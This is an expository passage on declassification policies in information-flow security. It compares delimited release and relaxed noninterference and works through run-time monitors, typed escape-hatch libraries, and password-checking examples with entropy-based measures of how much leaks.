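A monitor watches the program run and stops it before a forbidden release, so it needs no proof about the particular program. *Decentralized Delimited Release*, by Magazinius, Askarov and Sabelfeld, describes a monitor that keeps a copy of the starting memory. When the program assigns a secret expression to a low variable, the monitor looks for the same expression among the declared hatches. If it finds one, it evaluates the expression in both the current and the saved memory, and allows the assignment only if the two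 values are equal.

Monitors can accept programs with dangerous code that never runs. Sabelfeld's slides give this example:

```
l := l * l;
if l < 0 then l := h
```

The type system rejects the program because of `l := h`. A monitor never objects, because a square is never negative.

Whether the monitor stops the parity program depends on the secret. If `h` starts at 0 or 1, taking the parity changes nothing and the program finishes. If `h` starts at 6, its value is 0 at the release, and the monitor stops the program even though it is secure under delimited release. The monitor also matches hatches by their text. Given separate hatches for `x` and `y`, it blocks the release of `x + y`, even though anyone allowed to learn both numbers can add them.

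Stopping a program can reveal a secret. For example, the laundering program copies `h2` into `h1` and then releases `h1`. The monitor lets it finish if the two secrets were equal at the start and stops it otherwise. An observer who sees it finish learns `h2`, which no hatch permits. Delimited release does not rule out this leak, or other leaks through runs that never finish. For programs without input or output, the limit of one bit per run still applies, but in this example that bit reveals all of `h2` when the program finishes.

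Magazinius and colleagues built a prototype for a small subset of JavaScript. The prototype rewrites each script as the browser loads it, adding variables for the starting values and a check before each assignment. If a check fails, the script enters an endless loop. They cite earlier measurements in which this kind of rewriting made programs take 2 to 10 times as long to run.

Monitors are well suited to web pages, which often download or assemble code while they run, because a compiler can't check that code beforehand. In *Tight Enforcement of Information-Release Policies for Dynamic Languages*, Askarov and Sabelfeld (2009) proposed combining a monitor with static analysis performed during the run. Their policies cover what a program may release and where in the code it may do so.

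The static part helps because a monitor sees only the path that the program takes. A program adapted from Sabelfeld's slides shows the problem for monitors that adjust a variable's level as its contents change:

```
l := 1;
t := 0;
if h then t := 1;
if t = 0 then l := 0
```

At the end, `l` is 1 if `h` is true and 0 if it is false. When `h` is false, the first branch never runs, so nothing in that run shows that `t` depends on a secret. According to a theorem in the slides, no purely run-time monitor can catch every such leak and still accept all the programs that a comparable static analysis accepts. Magazinius and colleagues' monitor rejects some of those programs because it stops whenever a low variable would change inside a branch that depends on a secret. A hybrid of static analysis and run-time monitoring can examine the branch that the program did not take.

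### Hatches in a library

All these methods require a special checker, verifier or monitor. A library can instead enforce hatches through the type checker of an existing language. The application's trusted code creates a hatch and passes it as a function to untrusted code, which can lower the level of a secret only by calling such a function.

The Haskell module *SecLib.Declassification*, available on Hackage, defines an escape hatch as a function that takes a secret and returns either a less secret value or nothing. Trusted code can restrict a hatch, for instance to a fixed number of uses, and the restriction applies at run time.

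*A Dependently Typed Library for Static Information-Flow Control in Idris* (Gregersen, Thomsen and Askarov, 2019) presents DepSec, a library that moves such restrictions to compile time. In Idris, a type can express a condition on values. Trusted code gives a condition to a function called a hatch builder, which returns a hatch that works only when the caller supplies a proof that the condition holds.

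In a DepSec example, an auction program may reveal the highest of a list of secret bids. Trusted code fixes the list and requires that the released bid be in it and that no other bid be higher. Untrusted code can find the maximum however it likes, but it must return a proof along with the bid, and the compiler rejects the program if the proof is wrong. Sabelfeld and Myers's rules would instead require the program to compute the maximum inside the `declassify` expression. DepSec can also put the number of permitted uses into a function's type, so that a program that exceeds the limit doesn't compile.

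The proof for the auction takes about 40 lines. Untrusted code must also use only functions that always finish, because an endless computation could otherwise pass as a proof of anything. Gregersen and colleagues prove noninterference for the core of DepSec, but their proof leaves out declassification. The compiler checks each condition before a release, but no theorem yet shows that a complete program with hatches reveals only what the hatches allow.

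## How does relaxed noninterference use permitted functions as policies?

*Downgrading Policies and Relaxed Noninterference* (Li and Zdancewic, 2005) attaches the policy to the secret, whereas delimited release takes it from the program's text. For each secret, the user lists functions whose results count as public, such as "the remainder on division by 4". The program contains no `declassify`. A type checker follows each secret through the computation and determines whether it reaches the public output only through a listed function.

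### Writing a policy as a function

Li and Zdancewic write their policies in the lambda calculus, a compact notation for functions. In

$$\lambda x.\; x \bmod 4$$

the letter after $\lambda$ names the input and the part after the dot is the result. This function takes a number and returns its remainder on division by 4. To apply it to 7, put 7 in place of $x$, which gives 3.

A function with two inputs takes them one at a time. Applying $\lambda x.\lambda y.\; x = y$ to 7 gives $\lambda y.\; 7 = y$, a function that tests whether a number equals 7. If 7 is the secret, the policy makes this test public, so the program may run it on any public number. A password policy has this form, with the visitor's guess as $y$.

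Policies can use constants and operators such as addition and equality. A library routine such as a hash function can also serve as an operator. Policies can't contain loops or recursion, so every policy function terminates.

### Labels as sets of functions

A label is a non-empty set of these functions, and it takes the place of "high" or "low" in the type of a variable. If a function $n$ is in the label of a secret, the result of applying $n$ to the secret is public. Anyone can go on computing with a public value, so the label also permits whatever a program derives from that result. Li and Zdancewic define the full set of permissions of a label $l$ as

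$$S(l) = \{\, n' \mid n' \equiv m \circ n \ \text{ for some } n \in l \text{ and some } m \,\}$$

Here $m \circ n$ means "apply $n$, then apply $m$ to the result", and $\equiv$ means that a fixed list of rules can turn one function into the other. For example, a label containing only $\lambda x.\; x \bmod 4$ also permits a program to reveal whether 4 divides the secret, because this depends only on the remainder. The label doesn't permit $\lambda x.\; x \bmod 3$.

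High and low are now two particular labels. A constant function such as $\lambda x.\; 0$ returns the same value whatever the secret is, so a label with only this function means "never release". The identity function $\lambda x.\; x$ returns the secret itself, so its label means "public". Between them, a label with fewer permissions is at a higher level:

$$l_1 \sqsubseteq l_2 \iff S(l_2) \subseteq S(l_1)$$

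Each label in this table is higher than the one above it:

| Label | What a program may reveal about $x$ |
|---|---|
| $\{\lambda x.\; x\}$ (low) | everything |
| $\{\lambda x.\; x \bmod 4\}$ | the remainder on division by 4 |
| $\{\lambda x.\; (x \bmod 4) = 0\}$ | whether 4 divides $x$ |
| $\{\lambda x.\; 0\}$ (high) | nothing |

Data may always move to a higher label, since the move only removes permissions. If a public condition determines which of two values with different labels is used, the result needs a label that permits only what both labels permit.

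### Using up a policy step by step

Programs usually compute a permitted result in several small operations, and the checker needs a label for every intermediate value. Li and Zdancewic call each operation an action. After an action, the checker gives the new value a label describing what the program may still do with it.

Suppose a secret `u` has the policy

$$n_1 = \lambda x.\lambda y.\lambda z.\; (x \bmod y) = z$$

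The program may divide `u` by a public number and reveal whether the remainder equals another public number. Now it computes `u mod v`, where `v` is public. The action is $a = \lambda x.\lambda y.\; x \bmod y$, and the remaining policy is

$$n_2 = \lambda x.\lambda z.\; x = z$$

so the program may compare the remainder with a public number. To check this, perform the action first and then apply the remaining policy:

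$$\lambda x.\lambda y.\; n_2\,(x \bmod y) \;\equiv\; \lambda x.\lambda y.\lambda z.\; (x \bmod y) = z \;\equiv\; n_1$$

Together, the two steps make up the original policy. In general, an action $a$ downgrades label $l_1$ to label $l_2$, written $l_1 \overset{a}{\rightsquigarrow} l_2$, if every function that $l_2$ permits becomes a function that $l_1$ permits once $a$ comes before it. The type system uses this relation whenever an operator $\oplus$ combines a secret with public data:

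$$\frac{e_1 : \mathrm{int}_{l_1} \qquad e_2 : \mathrm{int}_{low} \qquad l_1 \overset{a}{\rightsquigarrow} l_2}{e_1 \oplus e_2 : \mathrm{int}_{l_2}} \qquad \text{where } a = \lambda x.\lambda y.\; x \oplus y$$

High always qualifies as $l_2$, so the checker can always assign a safe label to an operation's result. But a high result can't be downgraded further, so the checker looks for the lowest label it can find.

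Li and Zdancewic's main example has a secret that a program may reveal only by comparing the lowest 64 bits of its hash with public data:

```
x := hash(secret);
y := x mod 2^64;
if y = input then output := 1 else output := 0;
z := x mod 3
```

Here `input` and `output` are public. The labels develop as follows, with $s$ for the value itself and $p$ for the public number:

| Value | Remaining policy |
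|---|---|
| `secret` | $\lambda s.\lambda p.\; (\mathit{hash}(s) \bmod 2^{64}) = p$ |
| `x` | $\lambda s.\lambda p.\; (s \bmod 2^{64}) = p$ |
| `y` | $\lambda s.\lambda p.\; s = p$ |
| `y = input` | none needed: the result is public |
| `z` | $\lambda s.\; 0$ (high) |

The comparison completes the policy, so the program may branch on it and write to `output`. The last line takes a remainder, which is not a step towards the permitted comparison. The program may compute `z` and use it privately, but the checker would reject a program that published it.

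Only the action `hash` connects the labels of `secret` and `x`. Neither label is a higher or lower version of the other. If `secret` had the label of `x`, a program could compare the secret's last 64 bits with public data without hashing the secret first.

Loops are hard to handle in this scheme because each pass would use up part of a policy, and a policy has only finitely many steps. Li and Zdancewic therefore require the variables of a recursive function to be either high or low. They also make the result of an `if` high unless its condition is fully public.

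### The theorem

For a type-checked program $e$ with a public result, Li and Zdancewic prove that

$$e \;\equiv\; f\,(n_1\,\sigma_1)\,(n_2\,\sigma_2)\cdots(n_k\,\sigma_k)$$

where $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_k$ are secret inputs (the same one may appear more than once), each $n_j$ is in the label of $\sigma_j$, and $f$ contains no secret variable at all. In other words, one can rewrite the program as a part that never touches a secret and a handful of permitted functions that supply it with information.

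The public part of the hash program shows what the rewritten form looks like. Its permitted function, applied to the secret, gives the test $g = \lambda p.\; (\mathit{hash}(\mathit{secret}) \bmod 2^{64}) = p$. The rest is

$$f = \lambda g.\; \text{if } g(\mathit{input}) \text{ then } 1 \text{ else } 0$$

An attacker could write $f$ without knowing anything about the secret. If every secret is labeled high, the permitted functions are all constants, so the whole program is equivalent to one without secrets and the theorem reduces to noninterference.

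The proof first simplifies the program by substituting arguments into functions until only integer expressions, branches and recursive calls remain. It then goes through the typing rules to show that a value with an intermediate label is always equivalent to some action applied to a secret, possibly with public branches around it. When a further operation makes the value public, the accumulated action is one of the permitted functions.

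Like delimited release, the theorem does not cover leaks through runs that never finish. The rewriting rules allow an argument to be dropped if the function doesn't use it, even if computing that argument would never finish. A program that hangs for some secrets may therefore be equivalent, under these rules, to one that never hangs.

### Policies that involve two secrets

So far, each secret may combine only with constants and public data. Li and Zdancewic call such policies local. Local policies can't express a rule such as "both numbers are secret but their sum is public", and they also handle encryption badly. Under the policy $\lambda x.\lambda k.\; \mathit{encrypt}(x, k)$, the key $k$ has to be public data, so the checker would block a message that the program encrypted with its real, secret key but release one encrypted with a key that the attacker chose.

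Global policies solve this by referring to other secrets. To make the sum of $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ public, the label of $\sigma_1$ contains $\lambda x.\; x + \sigma_2$ and the label of $\sigma_2$ contains $\lambda x.\; \sigma_1 + x$. A user who wrote these by hand might easily forget one, so that one label permits the sum and the other forbids it. The user therefore writes one list of permitted expressions for the whole program, such as $\sigma_1 \bmod 2$ and $(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2) \bmod 8$, and the checker derives each secret's label by replacing that secret with the function's input.

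If the program computes `a + b` and the label of `a` permits adding $\sigma_2$, the checker must verify that `b` holds $\sigma_2$. If `b` also held $\sigma_1$, the sum would be twice $\sigma_1$, and publishing it would reveal $\sigma_1$. A confidentiality label can't show what `b` holds, because it describes what a program may do with a value, not where the value came from.

Li and Zdancewic therefore add an optional integrity label that records a value's origin and the operations that produced it. The type $\mathrm{int}\langle\sigma_2\rangle$ contains only values equal to $\sigma_2$. If `b` has this type, the checker can treat the addition as the action $\lambda x.\; x + \sigma_2$, which completes the policy. If the checker can't establish where `b` came from, the sum stays high.

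Global policies must also restrict what a program does with a released value. The program may compute with the value, but that computation can't mention any secrets. Otherwise, the program could release a harmless constant and add an unrelated secret to it, and the result would count as permitted.

### What the checker cannot decide

Li and Zdancewic give the policy $\lambda x.\lambda p.\; (x + p) * p$ as one that their type system cannot enforce. A program that computes `(x + y) * y`, with `y` public, follows it exactly. But the checker processes one operation at a time and has to label `x + y` before it reaches the multiplication. The natural candidate for that label, $\lambda s.\lambda q.\; s * q$, would let the program multiply the sum by any public number, while the policy requires the same number in the addition and the multiplication. No label can express that requirement, so the checker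 labels both the sum and the product high.

This example policy protects very little, because setting $p$ to 1 gives $x + 1$, and subtracting 1 gives $x$. A checker with some rules for arithmetic could derive that the policy permits the identity function and treat `x` as public from the start. Li and Zdancewic's rules cover substitution and branching, but not arithmetic.

Comparing two labels can also require a search. To show that one label permits everything another does, the checker must find, for each function $n_1$ in the second label, a function $n_2$ in the first and some $m$ with $n_1 \equiv m \circ n_2$. Finding $m$ is a case of higher-order unification, the problem of solving equations whose unknowns are functions, and no algorithm solves it in general. Li and Zdancewic expect hard cases to be rare, since usually one of the labels is high or low, or one set contains the other. For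 the hard cases, they propose trying every $m$ no longer than $n_1$ and then giving up. The only error a failed search can cause is that the checker rejects a secure program.

### How the equivalence rules change the guarantee

Both the meaning of a label and the theorem use $\equiv$, so the choice of rules for $\equiv$ affects which programs count as secure. Suppose the policy permits $x \bmod 4$ and a program publishes $x \bmod 2$. This is harmless, because anyone who knows $x \bmod 4$ can compute $x \bmod 2$. Relaxed noninterference accepts the program only if the rules can establish that $x \bmod 2 \equiv (x \bmod 4) \bmod 2$. Delimited release accepts it without any such rule, because two secrets with the same remainder on division by 4 have the same parity.

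The most generous rule would treat two programs as equivalent whenever they always produce the same result. Li and Zdancewic show that this rule would ruin the guarantee for a policy that permits comparing a secret with public numbers. A loop that compares the secret with 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops at the first match, returns the secret. Under this rule, the slow loop would be equivalent to the secret itself, so a program that published the secret in one step would count as secure.

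With the narrower rules, the one-step program fails and the loop passes. Relaxed noninterference can therefore distinguish two programs that reveal the same information at very different speeds. A partition of the secrets can't distinguish them, because both programs put every secret in its own class. Li and Zdancewic leave open which equivalence is the right one and how to state a criterion for choosing it.

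### Policy on the data, policy in the code

Li and Zdancewic present their work as a generalization of delimited release. Their theorem shows that a program with scattered, unmarked releases can be rewritten so that every release is explicit and matches a policy. The result resembles a program in which each secret appears only inside a `declassify`.

If escape hatches are written in the program rather than declared in a separate interface, anyone who can edit the program can add one, so a reviewer has to search the code for them. Relaxed noninterference instead attaches the permitted functions to the secret as a label, and untrusted code can use them but not add to them. Li and Zdancewic suggest that such code could come with a proof that it is equivalent to the permitted form. The recipient would need to trust only the equivalence rules and a small proof checker, not the type system that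 the code's author used.

Labels also prevent laundering in a different way. The program that copies `h2` into `h1` and then releases `h1` relies on the permission being attached to a variable's name. In Li and Zdancewic's system, the value from `h2` keeps its own label wherever the program puts it, so the checker doesn't need the sets of updated and declassified variables that Sabelfeld and Myers use.

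Relaxed noninterference concerns how a program can be rewritten, but it also implies a guarantee about pairs of runs, of the kind delimited release requires. Suppose a program has Li and Zdancewic's rewritten form, and two sets of secrets give the same results under all the permitted functions it uses. Then $f$ receives the same arguments in both runs and, if both finish, returns the same answer.

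A program can pass a two-run test without satisfying relaxed noninterference. Rajani and colleagues consider a function that doubles a secret number and returns the parity of the result. The answer is always 0, so the function passes any two-run test, even when the policy permits no release. It satisfies relaxed noninterference only if the rules can reduce $(2 * x) \bmod 2$ to 0.

### Interfaces in place of functions

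Later researchers kept the idea of a policy on the data but looked for labels that are easier to compare. *Type Abstraction for Relaxed Noninterference* (Cruz, Rezk and colleagues, 2017) replaced sets of functions with object-oriented interfaces, which list the methods that can be called on an object. Each value has a full type and a public interface. A string whose public interface contains only `length` may reveal its length but not its letters.

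The checker needs only two rules for method calls. If the method is in the public interface, the result has the level that the interface specifies. If the method exists only in the full type, the program may still call it, but the result is secret. Comparing labels becomes ordinary subtyping, which checks whether one interface offers everything that another does, so the checker doesn't have to search for an unknown function.

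Interfaces can also refer to themselves. Li and Zdancewic had ruled this out because it would have made their label order undecidable. PLEIAD's *ObSec* (2017), a tutorial from the University of Chile laboratory that built the language, gives an interface for a list of secret strings. A program may walk through the list and compare each element with a public string, and the rest of the list has the same interface.

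Another example in the tutorial permits a program to hash a password and then compare the hash. The checker accepts `password.hash().==(guess.hash())`. If the programmer adds 1 to both hashes before comparing them, the checker rejects the program, even though the sums are equal exactly when the hashes are. The interface for the hash offers only `==`, and the checker has no equivalence rules for cancelling the two additions.

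The guarantee compares two runs, as delimited release does. Cruz and Tanter (2019), in *Polymorphic Relaxed Noninterference*, illustrate it with strings that may reveal only their length. A program that publishes `x.length()` is secure, since any two strings of equal length give the same result. A program that publishes whether `x` equals "a" is not, because "a" and "b" have the same length but give different answers. It would be secure if it kept the answer private. They also add code that is generic in the policy, such as a function that joins two lists of secret strings whatever their elements may reveal. A function that searches a list and publishes the answer needs elements that permit comparison, so its type requires at least that permission.

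An interface can expose only the methods that a type already has. A standard string has no `encrypt` method, so this system can't express the policy that a password's encrypted form is public. *Existential Types for Relaxed Noninterference* (Cruz and Tanter, 2019) removes this restriction by hiding the secret's real type behind an invented name and supplying separate functions that work on it. In its account store example, a program can reveal only whether a user's salary exceeds 100,000 dollars, and only after a login. Checking the password returns a token that is required to fetch the salary, and the comparison is the only function that turns a salary into public data. Whoever writes these functions has to get them right, because the types wouldn't rule out one that simply returns the password.

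### Using an ordinary type checker

Ngo, Naumann and Rezk (2019), in *Type-based Declassification for Free (with appendix)*, enforce policies in the style of relaxed noninterference with a type checker that knows nothing about security. To permit the release of a secret number's parity, they give the program two things:

$$x : \alpha \qquad\qquad x_f : \alpha \to \mathrm{int}$$

The type $\alpha$ is opaque, so the program may store `x` or pass it around but can't do arithmetic with it. The function $x_f$ returns the parity as an ordinary integer. The checker accepts $x_f\,x$ but rejects `x mod 3`, because `mod` takes an integer and `x` has type $\alpha$.

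Security then follows from a theorem that John Reynolds proved in 1983. Roughly, code that receives a value of unknown type must treat two such values alike if the functions it was given return the same results for both. Under the parity policy, the code must therefore treat 2 and 4 alike, so it can't reveal a secret's remainder on division by 3, which differs between them.

The method loses some flexibility in return. The program has to call $x_f$ by name, and the checker rejects `x mod 2` even though it computes exactly what the policy permits. In the basic version, a program can't compute `x + 1` even if the result stays secret, though Ngo and colleagues describe a more complicated encoding that allows it. For policies on two secrets, they add a variable that stands for the pair instead of using integrity labels. The release function accepts only this variable, so a program can't pass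 it the same secret twice. An appendix extends the method to a large part of the programming language Standard ML.

Returning to a condition that compares two runs also loses the distinction that Li and Zdancewic's narrow rules preserved between comparing a secret and publishing it outright. If a policy permits comparing a secret with any public number, those comparisons can distinguish any two different secrets, so even a program that publishes the secret meets the two-run condition. The type checker still rejects that program, but the security theorem doesn't justify the rejection.

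### A policy next to the label

In Li and Zdancewic's system, a set of functions serves as the security level. Rajani and colleagues separate the level from the functions in a small language called DeCC. One part of a type gives the level, such as high or low, and another part, written as a box with a policy $\phi$ attached, gives the function that may release the contents. They expect this separation to allow different policies for different recipients. Types with such annotations are called graded types, and the ones in DeCC are also dependent because the annotation is itself a program in the language.

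A policy in DeCC can return a public number together with a second box that has its own policy, so a program can release a secret in stages. A program can also split a policy made of two functions in sequence and apply only the first, for instance when a user is entitled to a partly declassified value but not a public one. Splitting the policy requires a proof that the first function is secure on its own.

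Such proofs can cover functions that a type checker would reject. In one example from Rajani and colleagues, a function multiplies a secret by 4, takes the remainder on division by 2 and adds 10. The result is always 10, and once someone has proved that any two runs agree, programs may use the function as a policy. Rajani and colleagues checked DeCC's own security theorem in the proof assistant HOL4. The language has no recursion or changeable memory yet, so it can't express the wallet program.

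## How do the two definitions treat a password check?

Delimited release and relaxed noninterference both accept an ordinary login, but they disagree about a program that raises a public guess until it equals the password:

```
while not declassify(pwd = guess, low) do
  guess := guess + 1
```

If `guess` starts at 0 and the password is 5, the loop stops after six comparisons and leaves 5 in the public variable.

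### One loop, two verdicts

Under delimited release, the only hatch is `pwd = guess`, with both variables at their starting values. If two memories have passwords 5 and 7, and `guess` is 0 in both, the hatch is false in both, so the final public values must agree. They are 5 and 7, so the program violates delimited release. The type system also rejects the program, because the loop body updates `guess` and the loop condition declassifies it.

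The ordinary login `ok := declassify(pwd = guess, low)` passes because it publishes only the value of the hatch. The hatch permits one comparison, with the visitor's guess. To make the search legal, a programmer would have to declare a hatch for every possible password (`pwd = 0`, `pwd = 1` and so on). Only identical passwords agree on all of these hatches, so declaring `pwd` itself would permit the same releases.

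In Li and Zdancewic's system the loop contains no `declassify`, and the password carries the policy $\lambda x.\lambda y.\; x = y$. The type checker accepts the loop. Its counter is public, and comparing the password with a public number gives a public result. The program never changes the password, so each pass starts with the whole policy again. In the rewritten form that their theorem promises, the part without secrets is

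$$f = \lambda g.\; (\mathrm{fix}\; r(x) = \text{if } g(x) \text{ then } x \text{ else } r(x+1))\; 0$$

where $\mathrm{fix}$ defines a recursive function $r$, and $g$ is the permitted test "does the password equal this number?".

The verdicts differ because the hatch fixes `guess` at its starting value, while $y$ in the policy stands for any public number. Li and Zdancewic's policies can't refer to a particular public input, so no policy in their language can express the rule "compare the password only with what the visitor typed".

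Li and Zdancewic point out this attack themselves, but argue that it takes exponentially long. A password of $k$ random bits may need up to $2^k$ comparisons. At a billion comparisons a second, a 64-bit password could take almost 600 years to find, but a four-digit PIN would take at most 10 microseconds.

### Reading the policy as a mathematical function

This defense depends on how one reads the policy. Applying $\lambda x.\lambda y.\; x = y$ to the password 5 gives a function that returns true only for 5, and applying it to 7 gives a function that returns true only for 7. Different passwords always give different functions, so the policy puts each password in its own class, just as the identity function $\lambda x.\; x$ does. Sabelfeld and Sands conclude that if only the results of functions matter, permitting the comparison is equivalent to releasing the password.

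Li and Zdancewic's narrower equivalence rules treat the two policies as different, so an attacker can learn about the password only through the comparisons. This syntactic reading keeps the leak slow, which Sabelfeld and Sands consider a matter of when information is released as well as what is released.

The definition based on equivalence rules only roughly limits how fast an attacker can extract a secret, because the rules can change how long a program takes. For example, they treat $(\lambda x.\; x + x)\,e$ and $e + e$ as equivalent, but in a language that evaluates arguments first, the first computes $e$ once and the second computes it twice. Nesting ten such doublings turns one computation of $e$ into 1,024. Peng Li suggested to Sabelfeld and Sands that the definition could be restricted to equivalences that preserve running time. An attacker then couldn't extract a secret faster than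 by calling the permitted functions.

### Repeated logins

Delimited release rules out the search inside one run, but an attacker can run the loop outside the login program. A script on the attacker's computer can call the ordinary login program with guess 0, then guess 1, and so on. Each run satisfies delimited release under its own starting guess, but together the runs reveal the password, just as the rejected loop does.

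One could analyze the login server as a single program that reads one guess after another. The hatch `pwd = guess` would then cover only the initial value of `guess`, so the definition would reject an honest server that answered any later guess. If the hatch instead applied to each new guess, the definition would accept both the honest server and one that answers 10,000 guesses in a row.

### How much one guess reveals

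Whether repeated guessing matters depends on how much each answer gives away. Suppose a bank draws a four-digit PIN uniformly at random, so that each of the 10,000 possibilities is equally likely. Shannon entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

which comes to about 13.3 bits for the PIN. For a fixed guess, the leakage equals the entropy of the yes-or-no answer:

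$$\frac{1}{10000}\log_2 10000 + \frac{9999}{10000}\log_2\frac{10000}{9999} \approx 0.00133 + 0.00014 \approx 0.0015 \text{ bits}$$

A correct guess reveals all 13.3 bits, but this happens only once in 10,000 tries. A wrong guess leaves 9,999 candidates. Clark, Hunt and Malacaria plot the leakage of a single check against the entropy of the password. One check reveals all of a one-bit password, and the leakage shrinks towards zero as passwords get longer.

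Geoffrey Smith proposed a different measure in 2009, and the Aarhus University lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduce his argument. Smith starts from vulnerability, $V(X)$, the probability that an attacker guesses the secret correctly in one try. Min-entropy expresses vulnerability in bits as $\log_2 (1/V(X))$, and leakage is the decrease in min-entropy.

Before the login attempt, the attacker's chance of naming the PIN is 1 in 10,000. After seeing the answer, the attacker may name a PIN again. With probability 1/10,000 the login succeeded and the attacker is certain. Otherwise 9,999 candidates remain and a new guess is right with probability 1/9,999. The overall chance is

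$$\frac{1}{10000}\cdot 1 + \frac{9999}{10000}\cdot\frac{1}{9999} = \frac{2}{10000}$$

The chance has doubled, and a doubling counts as one bit. The same calculation works for longer series of different guesses:

| Different guesses tried | Chance that one was right | Shannon leakage (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0015 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.0044 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.15 | 6.7 |
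| 1,000 | 10% | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| 9,999 | 99.99% | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Shannon's measure averages over everything the attacker might see, while min-entropy leakage measures only the relative increase in the chance that the attacker's best next guess is right. Raising that chance from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 doubles it, which counts as one bit of leakage. That figure sounds alarming even though the account is almost as safe as before.

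Smith had a good reason for the change, though. Suppose one program publishes a random 64-bit secret in full if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes 1. Its Shannon leakage is only about 8.2 bits, yet an attacker learns the whole secret one time in eight. A second program that always publishes the last 9 bits has a higher Shannon leakage, 9 bits, but leaves the attacker one chance in $2^{55}$ of guessing the rest. Min-entropy correctly ranks the first program as leaking more, at about 61 bits compared with 9.

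Min-entropy can also assign the same leakage to two programs when one helps an attacker much more than the other. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) compares a password check with one step of a binary search, which reveals the half of the range that contains the secret. Both leak one bit of min-entropy, because both have two possible answers. Shannon's measure gives nearly 0 bits for the password check and 1 bit for the binary search step, which better matches what happens when the attacker repeats them. Fourteen binary search steps always identify a four-digit PIN, while fourteen guesses succeed with probability 0.14%. The paper concludes that no single measure is likely to suit every case.

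Measuring the worst case doesn't help either. When a login page accepts a guess, it reveals the whole password, so a measure based only on the most revealing answer gives the page the same score as a program that prints the password. Smith rejects such a measure for this reason.

### Salted hashes as hatches

Real systems seldom store passwords as they are. Sabelfeld and Myers apply their type system to UNIX-style checking, where the system stores a hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Before hashing, it appends a salt, a public string kept for each user, so that an attacker can't hash a dictionary once and compare the results with every account. The two main routines are:

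```
hash(pwd, salt) = declassify(buildHash(pwd || salt), low)
match(image, salt, query) = (image = hash(query, salt))
```

Here `||` joins two strings and `image` is the stored hash. The policy releases the hash, so the stored copy may also be public. A third routine replaces the stored hash when the user supplies the correct old password. The type system accepts all three routines, both for an honest user, whose query is secret, and for an attacker who types public guesses. Sabelfeld and Myers consider this reasonable because the attacker has to guess the password, which is unlikely to work if there are many possible passwords and the attacker knows little in advance.

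They also show how someone could abuse the routine to read an `n`-bit secret `h`. The attack reuses the loop that emptied the electronic wallet, but its test is now:

```
hash(sign(h - k + 1), 0) = hash(1, 0)
```

The function `sign` returns 1 for a positive argument, 0 for zero and -1 for a negative argument. Hashing hides nothing here, because the attacker can hash all three values and see which one matches. The test therefore reveals whether `h` is at least `k`, and both delimited release and the type system reject the attack, just as they reject the wallet attack.

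Sabelfeld and Sands object that hashes are still awkward as hatches. They give this program, in which `noncolliding(pwd)` is true if no other input has the same hash as the password:

```
l := declassify(hash(pwd), low);
if noncolliding(pwd) then l := pwd
```

The program publishes the password if no other password has the same hash, and otherwise publishes only the hash. Delimited release accepts this program. Suppose two memories agree on the hash. If the password in one has no collisions, the other must hold the same password, so both runs publish that password. If it has a collision, both runs publish only the hash, which is the same in both.

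If no two possible passwords have the same hash, the hatch `hash(pwd)` permits the same releases as `pwd`, by the rule that `e` and `f(e)` are equivalent when `f` is one-to-one. This is usually the case for short secrets. With 10,000 PINs and a 160-bit hash, a collision is extremely unlikely. A fixed salt doesn't change this, because it is public.

The objection also weakens the result for the bit-by-bit attack. Delimited release rejects that program when its only hatches are the ones in the loop. But if `h` is the password, the program also contains an ordinary `hash(h, salt)` hatch, and the hash has no collisions, then any two memories that agree on this extra hatch have the same `h`, so the definition accepts the attack. The type system still rejects it, as it does a direct `l := pwd`, so in practice the type system gives more protection than the definition it enforces.

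### Relative secrecy

Neither definition accounts for the attacker's effort. Volpano and Smith (2000) did so in *Verifying secrets and relative secrecy*, before either definition existed. They start from cash machines, which let anyone holding a lost card test whether a string is its PIN. Noninterference forbids such tests, but Volpano and Smith allow them because learning a long secret this way takes too long.

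Their type system has an operation, `match`, that compares a secret with public data and gives a public result. They prove that no program the type system accepts can leak secrets in time polynomial in the secret's length. If the secrets are random and long enough, the probability of a leak in that time is also negligible.

Fredrikson's *Lecture Notes on Relaxing Noninterference* outlines a proof of the polynomial-time result. Suppose a program could copy any $k$-bit secret into a public variable with at most $p(k)$ comparisons, where $p$ is a polynomial. For large enough $k$, the number of possible secrets, $2^k$, exceeds $p(k) + 1$, so there are at least two values, $x$ and $y$, that the program never tests when either is the secret. All its comparisons fail in both cases, so a deterministic program ends with the same public value in both, which is wrong for at least one of them.

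Li and Zdancewic defend their password policy with this argument, which compares two runs, as delimited release does, but also counts the password comparisons. They add that a reviewer can apply the argument to the policy alone, which is usually several orders of magnitude smaller than the program.

The theorem offers little assurance for a four-digit PIN, because it concerns secrets of growing length and a program can quickly try all 10,000 PINs. Fredrikson also notes that people choose passwords that are much easier to guess than random ones, and that a nondeterministic program could pick the right guess. Even without nondeterminism, Volpano and Smith found that in a model where threads run in step, some accepted concurrent programs leak a secret in time proportional to its length.

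`match` must test only for equality, because if it reported whether the secret was smaller than a public number, a binary search would find a $k$-bit secret in about $k$ steps. Li and Zdancewic criticize relative secrecy for being tied to one secret and one kind of release, so that a policy such as "the parity may leak" would need a different theory. Sabelfeld and Sands add that a guarantee about time can fail after a change to the program that doesn't affect its results. For example, an optimization could speed up a slow leak until it became practical.

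*Secure Introduction of One-way Functions* (Volpano, 2000) gives a matching result for stored hashes. It opens with another bit-by-bit attack, which sets one bit of `h` to 1 and checks whether the hash changes. If it doesn't, the bit was almost certainly 1 already. Volpano's type system blocks this attack by making public only the hash of the unmodified secret and whether that hash equals the hash of the user's input. The program may not change the variables that hold the secret and the input. Hashing anything else that depends on a secret gives a secret result.

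Volpano then proves that leaking the password through an accepted program is as hard as reversing the hash function. The proof replaces the program with one that can read the password's hash but not the password itself, and that can hash inputs of its choice and flip a coin. The coin flip replaces the comparison between the password and the user's input, whose result stays the same throughout the run because neither variable changes. The new program is at least as likely to find the password and takes at most a constant amount of extra time. Reversing the hash of a long random password is hard by assumption, so leaking the password is hard too.

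### Limiting the number of guesses

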